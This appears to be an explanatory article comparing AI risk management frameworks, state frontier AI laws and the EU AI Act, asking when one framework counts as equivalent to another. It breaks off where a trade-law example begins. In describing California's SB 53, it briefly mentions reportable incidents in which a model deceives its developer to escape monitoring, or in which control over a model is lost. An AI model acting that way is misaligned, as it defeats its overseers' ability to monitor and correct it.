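# How to judge whether two AI risk management frameworks are equivalent

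## What do AI risk management frameworks ask an organisation to do?

An AI risk management framework sets out how an organisation should identify, assess and reduce the harm its AI systems could cause. Government agencies, standards bodies and AI developers have published many frameworks, which overlap a good deal. A company that follows one often has to convince a customer or regulator that it has, in effect, followed another.

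Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. An outside auditor has certified that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. An American customer now wants proof that the company also meets the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The company could send a crosswalk, a table that pairs the provisions of one document with related provisions of another. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists one by Microsoft for these two texts, but cautions that a listing implies neither endorsement nor full coverage. Whether the crosswalk should satisfy the customer depends on what a company must do under each document.

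### The NIST AI RMF

NIST released version 1.0 of its framework on 26 January 2023, according to its main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. Use is voluntary. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes the framework as independent of sector and use case, so the same text is meant for a hospital, a bank and the seller of the ranking software.

The Core of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework sets out what an organisation should do, under four functions. Under Govern, the organisation sets up policies, responsibilities and training for handling AI risk. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests and tracks those risks, and under Manage, it decides how to respond, including whether to deploy the system at all. Each function is divided into categories, and each category into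 subcategories, which are short numbered statements such as Map 1.5. The tables in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Govern has 6 categories and 19 subcategories, Map has 5 and 18, Measure has 4 and 22, and Manage has 4 and 13.

To satisfy Govern 1.3, for example, an organisation needs a process for deciding how much risk management a system requires, given the organisation's risk tolerance (the level of risk it is prepared to accept). NIST publishes suggestions for each subcategory in a companion called the Playbook. Following the suggestions in the *Govern* chapter, the organisation writes policies for estimating how serious a system's effects could be and how likely they are. It chooses a scale, which may be as simple as red, amber and green. It then combines the two estimates into a score, typically by multiplying them, and places all its systems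 on the same scale.

The company with the ranking software might rate the impact of wrongly rejecting applicants at 4 out of 5 and the likelihood at 3 out of 5, which gives a score of 12. If its policy requires extra testing for scores above 10, the software gets it. A competitor with an identical product and score may have set its threshold at 15, and will release the product after routine checks. Both companies satisfy Govern 1.3 because each has a process based on its own risk tolerance. The subcategory doesn't set a threshold or limit how many applicants the software may wrongly reject.

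The organisation also determines and documents its own risk tolerance under Map 1.5. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Measure 2.6 comes closest to requiring a result, because the organisation must demonstrate that a system is safe before deployment and that its residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards, stays within the organisation's tolerance. This is easier for an organisation with a higher tolerance. NIST also says that development and deployment should stop where severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, but it gives no numerical threshold for either condition.

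"Meeting the AI RMF" has no fixed meaning, because NIST lets users choose among the categories and subcategories and describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps". A customer who wants proof therefore has to name the subcategories that matter to it, and preferably the evidence it will accept for each.

A comparison should also name the version of NIST's framework it uses. NIST has marked version 1.0 as under revision but has not yet issued a successor. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. One whole category, Govern 3, concerns workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, so the count of 72 subcategories may well change. NIST has supplemented version 1.0 with a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure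 in April 2026. The framework has kept its name so far, although NIST now files its AI work under a new heading. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last changed in September 2026, still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework".

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificate

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management system standard, which means it sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself rather than for what its product does. To conform, an organisation has to fulfil the main obligations, which are in clauses 4 to 10 (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2023).

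Clause 4 requires the company to work out its circumstances, its role (developer, provider or user of AI) and the scope of its management system. Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 covers planning, including most of the risk work, and clause 7 covers resources, competence, communication and documents. Clause 8 requires the company to carry out the risk assessments planned under clause 6. Clause 9 requires it to monitor and audit itself, and clause 10 requires it to correct the problems it found. Other management system standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, share this layout, so a company that already follows one of them can extend its management system to AI.

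Clause 4 lets the company set the boundaries of its management system. If the company includes only one division, "the organisation" in the rest of the text means that division alone, so the customer should check that the ranking software falls within the boundaries. Clause 4 also requires the company to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, while the White House wants the subject removed from the AI RMF.

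Clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42001 resembles Govern 1.3 of the AI RMF, and the crosswalk on NIST's site pairs Govern 1.3 with clauses 6.1.1 to 6.1.3. The company first sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then assesses each risk's possible consequences for the company, for individuals and for societies, and its likelihood where applicable. From these it determines the level of risk, which it compares with the criteria. The assessment process must be able to give consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. Finally, the company chooses how to treat the risks, and designated managers approve the plan and accept the residual risk. ISO/IEC 42001 is more detailed here than the AI RMF, but it also lets the company decide which risks are acceptable, so the company and its lenient competitor could both conform with their thresholds still at 10 and 15.

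The company must also choose controls, the standard's word for measures that maintain or modify a risk. Annex A lists 38 of them in nine groups, on matters such as AI policy, data quality, impact assessment, event logs and suppliers. The company decides which controls its risks call for, checks Annex A for any necessary ones it has missed, and adds its own where the annex does not cover a risk adequately. It then writes a statement of applicability, which names the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. A firm that buys a finished chatbot might leave out the control on acquiring data because it trains no models, but the company with the ranking software could hardly do so. Both may hold the same certificate, so a reader also needs the statement of applicability to see which controls each company considers necessary. Including a control does not guarantee that it works,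 and ISO/IEC concede in a note to the definition that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risk, including how an organisation can decide what level of risk to accept. It supplies the method that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open, but because it is guidance, it adds no requirements for an auditor to check.

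Conformity assessment is any testing, inspection, audit or certification that shows whether an organisation or a product meets a requirement. Certification is an independent body's written confirmation that it has checked an organisation or a product against a named standard and found that it conforms. Accreditation is formal confirmation that a certification body is competent to certify. ISO/IEC 42001 certification applies to the management system. An auditor can fault the company for having no risk criteria or for leaving out a control without a reason, but the certificate does not cover the accuracy of the ranking software.

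### Frontier safety frameworks and the EU AI Act

Developers of the most capable AI models write a different kind of document, the frontier safety framework, which is a published policy for managing severe risks from those models, such as help with building biological weapons. Each developer writes these rules for itself, although US states have begun to pass laws about them. *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that California, New York and Illinois let developers meet some state duties by complying with federal standards that are "substantially equivalent".

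The EU AI Act of 2024 makes risk management a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), explains that these providers must run quality and risk management systems and maintain them once the product is on the market. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. These standards will give providers a recognised way to meet their duties under the Act.

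### Activities and results

A process-based requirement prescribes an activity, such as assessing risks once a year, while an outcome-based requirement prescribes a measurable result, such as a maximum failure rate. The left-hand column below paraphrases three subcategories of the AI RMF. The right-hand column gives rules on the same subjects, invented for illustration.

| Subject | Process-based requirement | Outcome-based counterpart |
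|---|---|---|
| Bias (Measure 2.11) | Evaluate fairness and bias, and document the results | Error rates for any two groups of applicants may differ by at most 2 percentage points |
| Security (Measure 2.7) | Evaluate security and resilience, and document them | At most 5 of the 1,000 attacks in a named test set may succeed |
| Shutdown (Manage 2.4) | Have mechanisms, and people responsible, for deactivating a system that departs from its intended use | Staff must be able to switch the system off within 60 seconds of an alarm |

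If the company tests its software and finds that it wrongly rejects 9% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women, recording those figures is enough to satisfy the evaluation duty in Measure 2.11. Other subcategories call for a response, but Manage 1.3 lists accepting a risk as one option. Under the rule in the right-hand column, the software fails by nine points, however well the company documents the results.

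The outcome rule also has weaknesses. Somebody has to decide which errors count, which groups to compare and whose applications to use as test data, and a company can tune its software to the test. A numerical limit also doesn't protect against harms that its drafters did not think of. Process rules can address such harms, because under Measure 3.1 an organisation keeps looking for unanticipated risks, and under Measure 3.2 it considers ways to track risks that have no metric yet.

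NIST calls the contents of its Core "outcomes", which can be confusing because most of them are process-based requirements in the sense used here. They describe a state of the organisation, such as having a policy, a person responsible or documented findings. An organisation can meet all of these requirements without any change in how often its software is wrong.

### Why the authors of frameworks prefer process

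A single numerical limit would be too strict for some uses of AI and too lax for others, which is one reason the frameworks don't set one. For example, a two-point gap in error rates may be tolerable in software that recommends films but not in software that reads cancer scans. ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations of any size and type, and NIST regards acceptable risk as highly dependent on context and application.

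Methods for measuring AI risk are also immature. NIST acknowledges that experts have not agreed on robust and verifiable ways to measure it, and that metrics can oversimplify or be gamed. Laboratory results may not hold in real use, and the firm that builds a system may use different metrics from the firm that deploys it. Where software replaces human judgement, a fair comparison needs a human baseline, which is hard to establish. Few employers, for example, could state the error rate of their own recruiters. Measurement had not improved much by late November 2026, when NIST was still collecting comments on a draft about how to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI system. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), uses "SI" (super intelligence) where the agency used to write "AI".

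The other reason is the pace of change. ICC concedes that standards bodies often work more slowly than AI developers, and some systems keep learning after release, so their behaviour changes. A duty to test every new version therefore stays useful for longer than a limit tied to one test, which can be out of date before the standard containing it is published.

These reasons are good for a general framework but weaker for a narrow one. Uses vary much less within a single industry, yet the components of OCC (2026), a framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency for examiners of US banks, are still mostly activities: risk classification, human oversight, data governance, testing and internal audit. Outcomes can also sometimes be measured. For example, anyone with enough applications and a sound record of who was qualified can count the wrongful rejections in each group. Such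 cases probably lack agreement on how large a gap to allow, which is a judgement about fairness and cost that engineers cannot make for everyone else. NIST comes close to admitting this when it writes that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where the problem of specifying a tolerance remains unsolved.

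## What does "equivalent" mean, and what do AI laws require?

Two risk management frameworks can be equivalent in their wording, the activities they require, how strictly outsiders check compliance, or the risk that remains in the resulting systems. Equivalence in one of these doesn't guarantee equivalence in the others. Several American states and the EU have written laws that let a company meet a duty, or defend itself in court, by following another document. These laws differ in what must be compared, and Texas's law requires no comparison.

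### Four senses of the word

Identical text is the easiest kind of equivalence to check, because anyone can compare two documents side by side. New York came close to it in March 2026, when it rewrote its law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) to follow California's. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck finds that both laws require large developers to publish a frontier safety framework on the same ten topics. One difference is that the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic in California and how it "handles" each topic in New York. Gluck thinks this may make no practical difference, although "handles" could suggest that New York expects more than a description. Even identical text can be applied differently. Two companies can both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates,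 for example, with different boundaries and different controls.

Differently worded documents can also require the same activities. For example, one scoring process could satisfy both Govern 1.3 of the NIST AI RMF and clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001. But ISO/IEC 42001 also requires repeatable results, so a company with a loosely defined red, amber and green scale might satisfy Govern 1.3 and still fail an ISO audit.

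Two laws can require the same risk management activities but differ in how strongly they check that developers carry them out. Illinois passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026. It requires a developer's framework to cover nearly word for word the same topics as New York's law, as published by the New York State Senate, but only Illinois will also require an independent audit. New York's original act required an audit too, but the state dropped that requirement in the March rewrite, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. A developer must therefore write much the same framework in both states, but outsiders will have better grounds in Illinois for believing that the developer follows it.

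Residual risk is what matters most to the people a system affects. Two employers might use the same software to rank job applicants. One has a recruiter review every application the software rejects, while the other uses the software only to sort applications, never to reject them. Their activities differ, yet their applicants could face about the same chance of wrongful rejection. Finding out would require counting the wrongful rejections, which is much more work than comparing two documents.

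### "At least as strict" runs one way

In ordinary speech, if A is equivalent to B, then B is equivalent to A. Customers and regulators usually need less than that. The American customer in the earlier example wants to know whether a company that meets ISO/IEC 42001 also meets the parts of the AI RMF that matter to the customer. It has no reason to care whether a company that follows the AI RMF would satisfy an ISO auditor.

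Let C_A be the set of all possible companies that comply with framework A, and C_B the same set for framework B. Compliance with A suffices for B only if every company in C_A is also in C_B, written C_A ⊆ C_B. The frameworks have the same set of compliant companies (C_A = C_B) only if C_B ⊆ C_A as well. If A is strictly tougher than B, C_A is the smaller set and lies inside C_B.

California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York gives 72 hours. A developer that always meets New York's deadline therefore also meets California's, but one that takes 100 hours meets only California's.

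Even this comparison depends on when each reporting period starts. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. If "discovery" could come more than 12 days before reasonable belief, a developer that took the full 72 hours allowed in New York might miss California's deadline. That reading seems strained, since a developer can hardly discover an incident without reason to believe in it, but anyone comparing the laws carefully has to rule it out.

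A framework's set includes only companies that meet all its requirements, so one extra requirement can stop it from containing another framework's set. California's law forbids retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, while New York removed its corresponding section in March. New York requires large developers to file a statement about their ownership, and California doesn't. A developer could therefore comply with New York's act while breaching California's retaliation rule, or comply with California's law without filing New York's ownership statement. Neither law as a whole is at least as strict as the other, even though New York has the shorter deadline.

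If a company could comply with A and still fail B, then A does not suffice for B. Examples of companies that meet both prove much less. If ten companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates all meet the AI RMF, they may have done more than the standard required. For A to suffice, even a company that does only the minimum A requires must meet B.

A customer with a single supplier can avoid the general question. It only needs to know whether that supplier belongs in C_B, and it can ask for evidence directly. A legislature can't do this because it writes rules for companies that may not exist yet.

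Legislators also tend to relax the test. A rule that need only be "substantially equivalent" can pass if C_A lies inside a slightly enlarged C_B that also includes companies that narrowly miss a requirement. Any dispute will then be about how large a miss is allowed.

### The same framework with a hundredfold difference in risk

Suppose frameworks A and B have identical wording. Each requires a firm to choose a risk tolerance, measure how often its system makes a serious error, and release the system only if the error rate is within the tolerance. One firm accepts 1 serious error in 100 uses, and another accepts 1 in 10,000. Both measure honestly, and each finds that its system's error rate is exactly at its limit.

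Both firms comply with both frameworks. Over a million uses, the first firm's system makes about 10,000 serious errors and the second firm's about 100. The first system's error rate (0.01) is about 100 times the second's (0.0001).

The frameworks have the same text and require the same activities, C_A equals C_B, and one auditor could check both firms by the same method. The gap in risk comes from the form of the rule. If r is a system's error rate and t is the firm's tolerance, the firm complies when r ≤ t. It can comply by making the system safer, which lowers r, or by becoming more tolerant, which raises t.

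Suppose both frameworks instead fixed t at 1 in 1,000. The first firm would now fail both. Any firm that passed would have an error rate of at most 1 in 1,000, but passing firms could still differ in risk, since one might be at that limit and another at 1 in 10,000. A buyer who needs to know the actual rate would still have to ask for it.

Firms in the same market may settle on similar tolerances, because customers, insurers and courts punish the careless ones. Firms using two frameworks without limits might then have similar levels of risk. But the similarity would come from the market, and it could disappear without any change to either framework. Someone would also have to measure the risk to know that the similarity existed.

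The state laws on frontier models have the same gap. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, requires a large frontier developer to document how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, and then to comply with its own document. A cautious developer and a bold one can choose very different thresholds and both comply. Gluck points out that California and New York also don't require any specific test.

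New York's original act prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", where critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages, from certain kinds of model conduct. Courts would have had to interpret the vague word "unreasonable", but a developer could not have met the rule just by documenting its work. The March rewrite brought New York's text closer to California's and, Cooley reports, removed this prohibition, which was the closest the act came to limiting residual risk.

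### California's clause, step by step

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These incidents include a death or injury that results from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or from loss of control over the model. Certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring also count.

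Section 22757.13 lets a developer satisfy this reporting duty through a federal rule. Suppose a federal agency publishes guidance under which developers report such incidents to it within 10 days.

Under subdivision (h), the Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for incident reporting are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The invented guidance's ten-day deadline is stricter than California's 15 days, so it passes on that point. The Office would still have to compare the other standards, including which incidents must be reported. It would also have to check whether the guidance matches California's separate requirement that developers alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an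 imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Designation has no effect on a developer until the developer declares to the Office, under subdivision (i), that it intends to comply through the federal document. From then on, the state treats it as compliant with the section to the extent that it meets the federal standards. If it reports to the federal agency on day 8, it has also met its California duty, even if it sends nothing to the state.

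The choice binds the developer, because failing to comply with the designated document itself violates California's law. If the developer reports on day 12, it has missed the federal deadline and so broken California's law, even though the ordinary state rule would have allowed three more days. Even if the invented guidance carried no penalty of its own, a large developer that had opted into it could face California's civil penalty, which Gluck puts at up to $1 million per violation.

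The arrangement ends when the developer revokes its declaration or the Office revokes the regulation. Subdivision (j) requires the Office to revoke the regulation once the federal document no longer meets the conditions. That could happen if the federal agency relaxed its deadline to 30 days, or if California shortened its own to 72 hours, because the federal document is compared with the state's current requirements.

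This clause compares activities, namely what a developer reports and how quickly. The federal document's purpose must relate to catastrophic risk, but the Office doesn't have to find that the document reduces any risk. A developer that uses the clause must still publish a frontier safety framework, follow it, and meet its other duties under SB 53.

The modest scope fits the rest of the act. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as "very light-touch", relying on transparency to ensure safety. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature admits that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". A federal rule can match California's requirements without showing whether developers take that care.

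### New York copies the clause and Illinois widens it

The amended RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its equivalence clause, in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), follows California's almost phrase by phrase. Illinois's SB 315 applies the same mechanism to much more of the law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
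| Agency's power | May designate a federal document by regulation | May designate a federal document by regulation | Must designate at least one on its website |
| What the federal document must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, handling of catastrophic risk, independent audits |
| State duties it can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act |
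| State's ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Copies of federal reports to the state | Not required | Required at the same time | Not required |
| If the document stops qualifying | Agency must revoke the regulation | Agency must revoke the regulation | Agency must update its guidance |

Because each state compares the federal document with its own rule, one document can qualify in one state and fail in another. The invented 10-day guidance is stricter than California's rule and far looser than New York's. A 4-day deadline would be harder to judge, because it exceeds New York's by 24 hours and none of the three acts defines "substantially equivalent". The New York office would have to decide whether it qualifies. A federal deadline of 72 hours or less would satisfy all three states, at least on timing.

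New York's requirement about copies fixes a weakness in California's clause. Reporting an incident to the federal government takes a developer the same effort as reporting it to California, but California could treat the developer as compliant without ever learning of the incident. New York's office will receive each report when the federal authority does.

Illinois's clause covers audits as well as activities. The federal document must require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A federal rule that copied SB 315's reporting duties word for word but relied on developers to check their own compliance would fail.

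SB 315's condition on catastrophic risk is harder to interpret. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate that risk "in ways that are substantially equivalent to this Act". Illinois accepts stricter federal rules for reporting and audits, but this condition omits the words "or stricter than". A federal licensing system that required government approval before any developer could release a frontier model might reduce risk more than SB 315 does. But it would work very differently, and someone reading the condition literally could refuse to designate it. The state agency would probably look for a way to avoid that result. Still, the wording shows that the drafters were comparing methods more than results.

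In Illinois, a federal document can also replace requirements that the agency doesn't have to compare. The conditions cover only reporting, catastrophic risk and audits, but a developer that opts in counts as compliant with the whole act. The act also requires large developers to file an annual ownership disclosure statement and pay a fee, and a qualifying federal rule need not contain anything similar. The act could be read as excusing the developer from those duties, or the words "to the extent that" could limit the relief to subjects that the federal rule covers. The second reading makes more sense of the act, but the text is ambiguous. California and New York avoid this problem because a federal document there replaces only the requirements it is compared with.

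### No federal rule to designate yet

As of early December 2026, none of the three states appears to have designated a federal document. New York and Illinois have had little opportunity. Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July and takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's act, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*, a law firm's overview. The first full-time hire at the New York office that would make the designation was reported only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

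California has been able to use its clause since January, but there is little for it to designate. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 federal bills had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by mid-September. One of them would impose transparency, incident-reporting and outside-audit duties on developers of advanced AI. That is roughly what Illinois requires, so the bill would be a natural candidate for designation if Congress passed it. Illinois has ordered its agency to designate at least one federal document, which the agency can't do if none qualifies.

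A guidance document could also serve, and an agency could write one without an act of Congress. NIST's AI RMF already exists, but it would almost certainly fail. Under Manage 4.3, an organisation communicates incidents to the relevant parties, but the subcategory sets no deadline. A developer could follow it and report after 60 days, so following the AI RMF does not suffice for any of the three state rules.

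Federal action might also make the clauses pointless. Cooley notes that the White House has urged Congress to preempt state AI laws, or override them with federal law. If Congress did, developers would have no state duties left to satisfy by other means, and nobody would need to decide whether the federal rule was equivalent to the state laws it replaced.

### Texas and Colorado

The company with the ranking software doesn't train frontier models, so the three acts above don't apply to it. Texas and Colorado passed laws for a much wider range of businesses, and both laws refer to general risk management frameworks.

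The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in force since January 2026, prohibits a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. It also contains a safe harbour, a clause that protects defendants from liability if they meet certain conditions. A defendant can rely on it after discovering its own violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognised risk management framework for AI systems.

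TRAIGA does not require the other framework to be as strict as NIST's. The word "substantially" describes how well the defendant follows its chosen framework, not how the two frameworks compare. ISO/IEC 42001 would presumably count as internationally recognised, so the company could rely on it in Texas without any crosswalk. A court can establish that a framework is well known more easily than it can compare NIST's 72 subcategories with a set of ISO clauses, but a well-known framework can be undemanding. The clause also does not specify who must recognise the framework, so a new industry code with a few prominent supporters would be a difficult case.

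The Texan approach has some merit. The framework is used to show that the defendant's internal review was serious, and many different frameworks could show that. The prohibitions still apply, and the defendant must also have found its own violation. The approach would be much harder to defend if following any recognised framework counted as compliance with the whole act.

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, included an equivalence test. The act required businesses that used high-risk AI systems for important decisions, including hiring, to run a risk management programme. In judging whether a programme was reasonable, the state would have considered the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001, or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. The other framework qualified only if its standards were substantially equivalent to, or more stringent than, the act's requirements. Colorado's attorney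 general could designate further frameworks.

The same condition appeared in a defence for businesses that found and corrected their own violations. The business had to prove the defence, so any argument about equivalence would have come after a violation. California's procedure gives a developer more certainty because the state decides whether the federal document is equivalent before anyone relies on it.

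Colorado's legislature named the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 outright and applied the equivalence test only to other frameworks, which it compared with the act itself. Nobody had to show that the two named documents met that standard. The act contained specific duties, such as telling people about an adverse decision and giving them a chance to appeal. A company can satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 without offering rejected applicants an appeal, so another framework with the same omission might have failed the test even though ISO/IEC 42001 was accepted.

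No court or regulator had to resolve this, because Colorado postponed the act to June 2026 and then repealed it in May, before it took effect.

### The EU's "alternative adequate means"

The EU AI Act has a more open test for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Article 53 requires these providers to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy, among other duties. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

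A provider can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice under Article 56. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers may also use harmonised standards once they exist. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses.

Some companies need this route. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

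The American clauses and the EU test compare different things. California compares one reporting rule with another, while the Commission has to judge whether a provider's own measures fulfil the duties in the Act, even if they don't resemble the code at all. This makes the EU test closer to trade law, under which a different rule can count if it achieves the importing country's aim. The Commission also decides for one provider at a time whether it belongs to the set of compliant companies described earlier. A favourable decision for one provider doesn't make its internal policy an acceptable substitute for others.

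In practice, the code may still become the standard for judging other frameworks. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that providers that have not signed the code could submit a gap analysis, which compares their own measures with those in the code. It also warns that these providers may receive more requests for information. A provider with an unusual but effective method would then have to explain each departure from a voluntary code. The comparison would help the Commission because assessing a list of differences is much faster than assessing an entire safety programme.

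The test also does not establish that residual risk is the same. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but sets no numerical limit on the risk that may remain, and under the code each signatory defines its own criteria for acceptable systemic risk. Two signatories can therefore differ as the two firms in the example did. When the Commission assesses a provider outside the code, it has no common figure to compare the result with.

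### An Illinois bill that would have accepted EU rules

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced as SB 3444 in February, would have given the EU code direct effect in state liability law. The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published and followed a safety protocol and published a report on each new model. A developer with a substantially similar protocol could have met these conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements under Article 56, the article behind the code of practice. An agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation would also have met them.

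The Illinois bill's drafters had judged in advance how the EU requirements compared with the state's, so no Illinois official would have made the comparison. The bill contained no procedure for withdrawing that judgement if the EU later weakened its code. It also accepted compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework without saying who would decide what was similar. A court would probably have had to decide this in a lawsuit over a disaster, with the developer's whole liability at stake. In California, a mistake about equivalence affects only incident reporting.

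OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444 and then distanced itself from the bill's central provision, a liability safe harbor. In written testimony from May, the company said "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (quoted in Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*, a post on an Illinois politics site). OpenAI said it had backed the bill as a step towards harmonisation with emerging national standards.

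The Senate sent SB 3444 back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, the day the bill's deadline expired, and its status page lists no floor vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). SB 315 became law about six weeks later. The equivalence clause in SB 315 accepts only federal documents, so signing the EU code doesn't count as compliance with the Illinois law.

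## How does trade law decide that different rules achieve the same end?

California, New York and Illinois let developers substitute only federal documents for the states' own rules on frontier AI. By contrast, World Trade Organization (WTO) treaties have required member governments since 1995 to consider foreign rules for goods and food. WTO members include the United States, the EU and China. An importing country keeps its own aims and judges whether a foreign rule or test serves them well enough. This works best when the country can state how much risk it accepts, but most AI risk management frameworks leave that decision to the company.

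### Two concessions in the treaty on goods

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT) covers industrial and agricultural products. Governments may regulate these products for purposes such as safety, environmental protection or national security, but may not restrict trade more than the purpose requires.

Article 2.7 of the TBT Agreement requires a government to give "positive consideration" to accepting another member's technical regulations as equivalent to its own, even if they differ, provided it is satisfied that they "adequately fulfil the objectives" of its own regulations. A technical regulation is a mandatory rule about a product's characteristics or related production methods.

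Article 6 covers conformity assessment. Whenever possible, a government must accept the results of tests and inspections done in other member countries, even if the procedures differ from its own, provided it is satisfied that those procedures give equivalent assurance that a product meets the applicable rules. It may want to discuss whether the foreign laboratories are competent and will stay competent, and it must take accreditation into account as a sign of competence. It may also accept results only from laboratories that the exporting country has designated.

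Suppose an importing country requires every electric heater to have a metal guard, so that children can't touch the hot surface. The exporting country has no rule about guards but bans heaters whose outer surface gets hotter than 45 °C. The importing country has four options.

| What the importing country accepts | Heaters it lets in | Where laboratories may test them |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the foreign rule nor foreign tests | Those with a guard | In the importing country |
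| The foreign rule (Article 2.7) | Those with a guard, and those that stay below 45 °C | In the importing country |
| Foreign tests (Article 6) | Those with a guard | In either country |
| Both | Those with a guard, and those that stay below 45 °C | In either country |

The importing country has to decide that a cool surface protects children well enough without a guard before it can accept the foreign rule, but it only has to trust the laboratories to accept foreign tests. If it accepts the tests alone, a heater without a guard still fails, however cool it stays and however good the laboratory is. A foreign AI certificate can be inadequate for the same reason, because a competent auditor may have checked the system against requirements that the importing country doesn't consider sufficient.

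Article 2.7 is a weak duty, because a government must consider the foreign rule but decides for itself whether to accept it. Britain and India used almost the same words in their trade agreement thirty years later (UK government, *UK-India CETA Chapter 7 Technical Barriers to Trade*). Article 6 of the TBT Agreement is somewhat stronger on accepting results, but it only encourages governments to negotiate mutual recognition agreements.

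Equivalence is easier to judge when rules specify a product's performance instead of its design, and Article 2.8 of the treaty also requires governments to write technical regulations that way wherever appropriate. The 45 °C limit is a performance rule, and a manufacturer can meet it with insulation, a fan or a weaker heating element. Most requirements in the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 concern neither performance nor design.

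### Food safety and the level of protection

A separate treaty, the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS), covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from contaminated food, pests and disease. Under Article 4, governments "shall accept" a different foreign measure as equivalent if the exporting country objectively demonstrates that the measure achieves the importing country's "appropriate level" of protection. The exporting country must also give reasonable access for inspection and testing.

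Article 4 therefore puts the burden of proof on the exporting country, which Article 2.7 of the TBT Agreement does not expressly do. But Article 4 also gives the importing country less freedom to refuse, because it must accept the measure once the exporting country has met that burden.

The appropriate level of protection is how much protection a country chooses to give people, animals or plants in its territory. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international body for food standards, notes that it is also called the "acceptable level of risk". It resembles a risk tolerance, except that a government sets it for everyone who sells the product. A country may choose a stricter level than international standards would achieve if it has a scientific justification or has set that level under the treaty's rules on risk assessment. It may not vary the level arbitrarily between situations if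 this results in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

### A determination, step by step

The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Guidelines on the Judgement of Equivalence of Sanitary Measures* (2003) set out a nine-step procedure. Suppose an importing country requires producers to heat apple juice to kill a dangerous bacterium, and an exporting country wants its producers to use high pressure instead. The figures below are invented.

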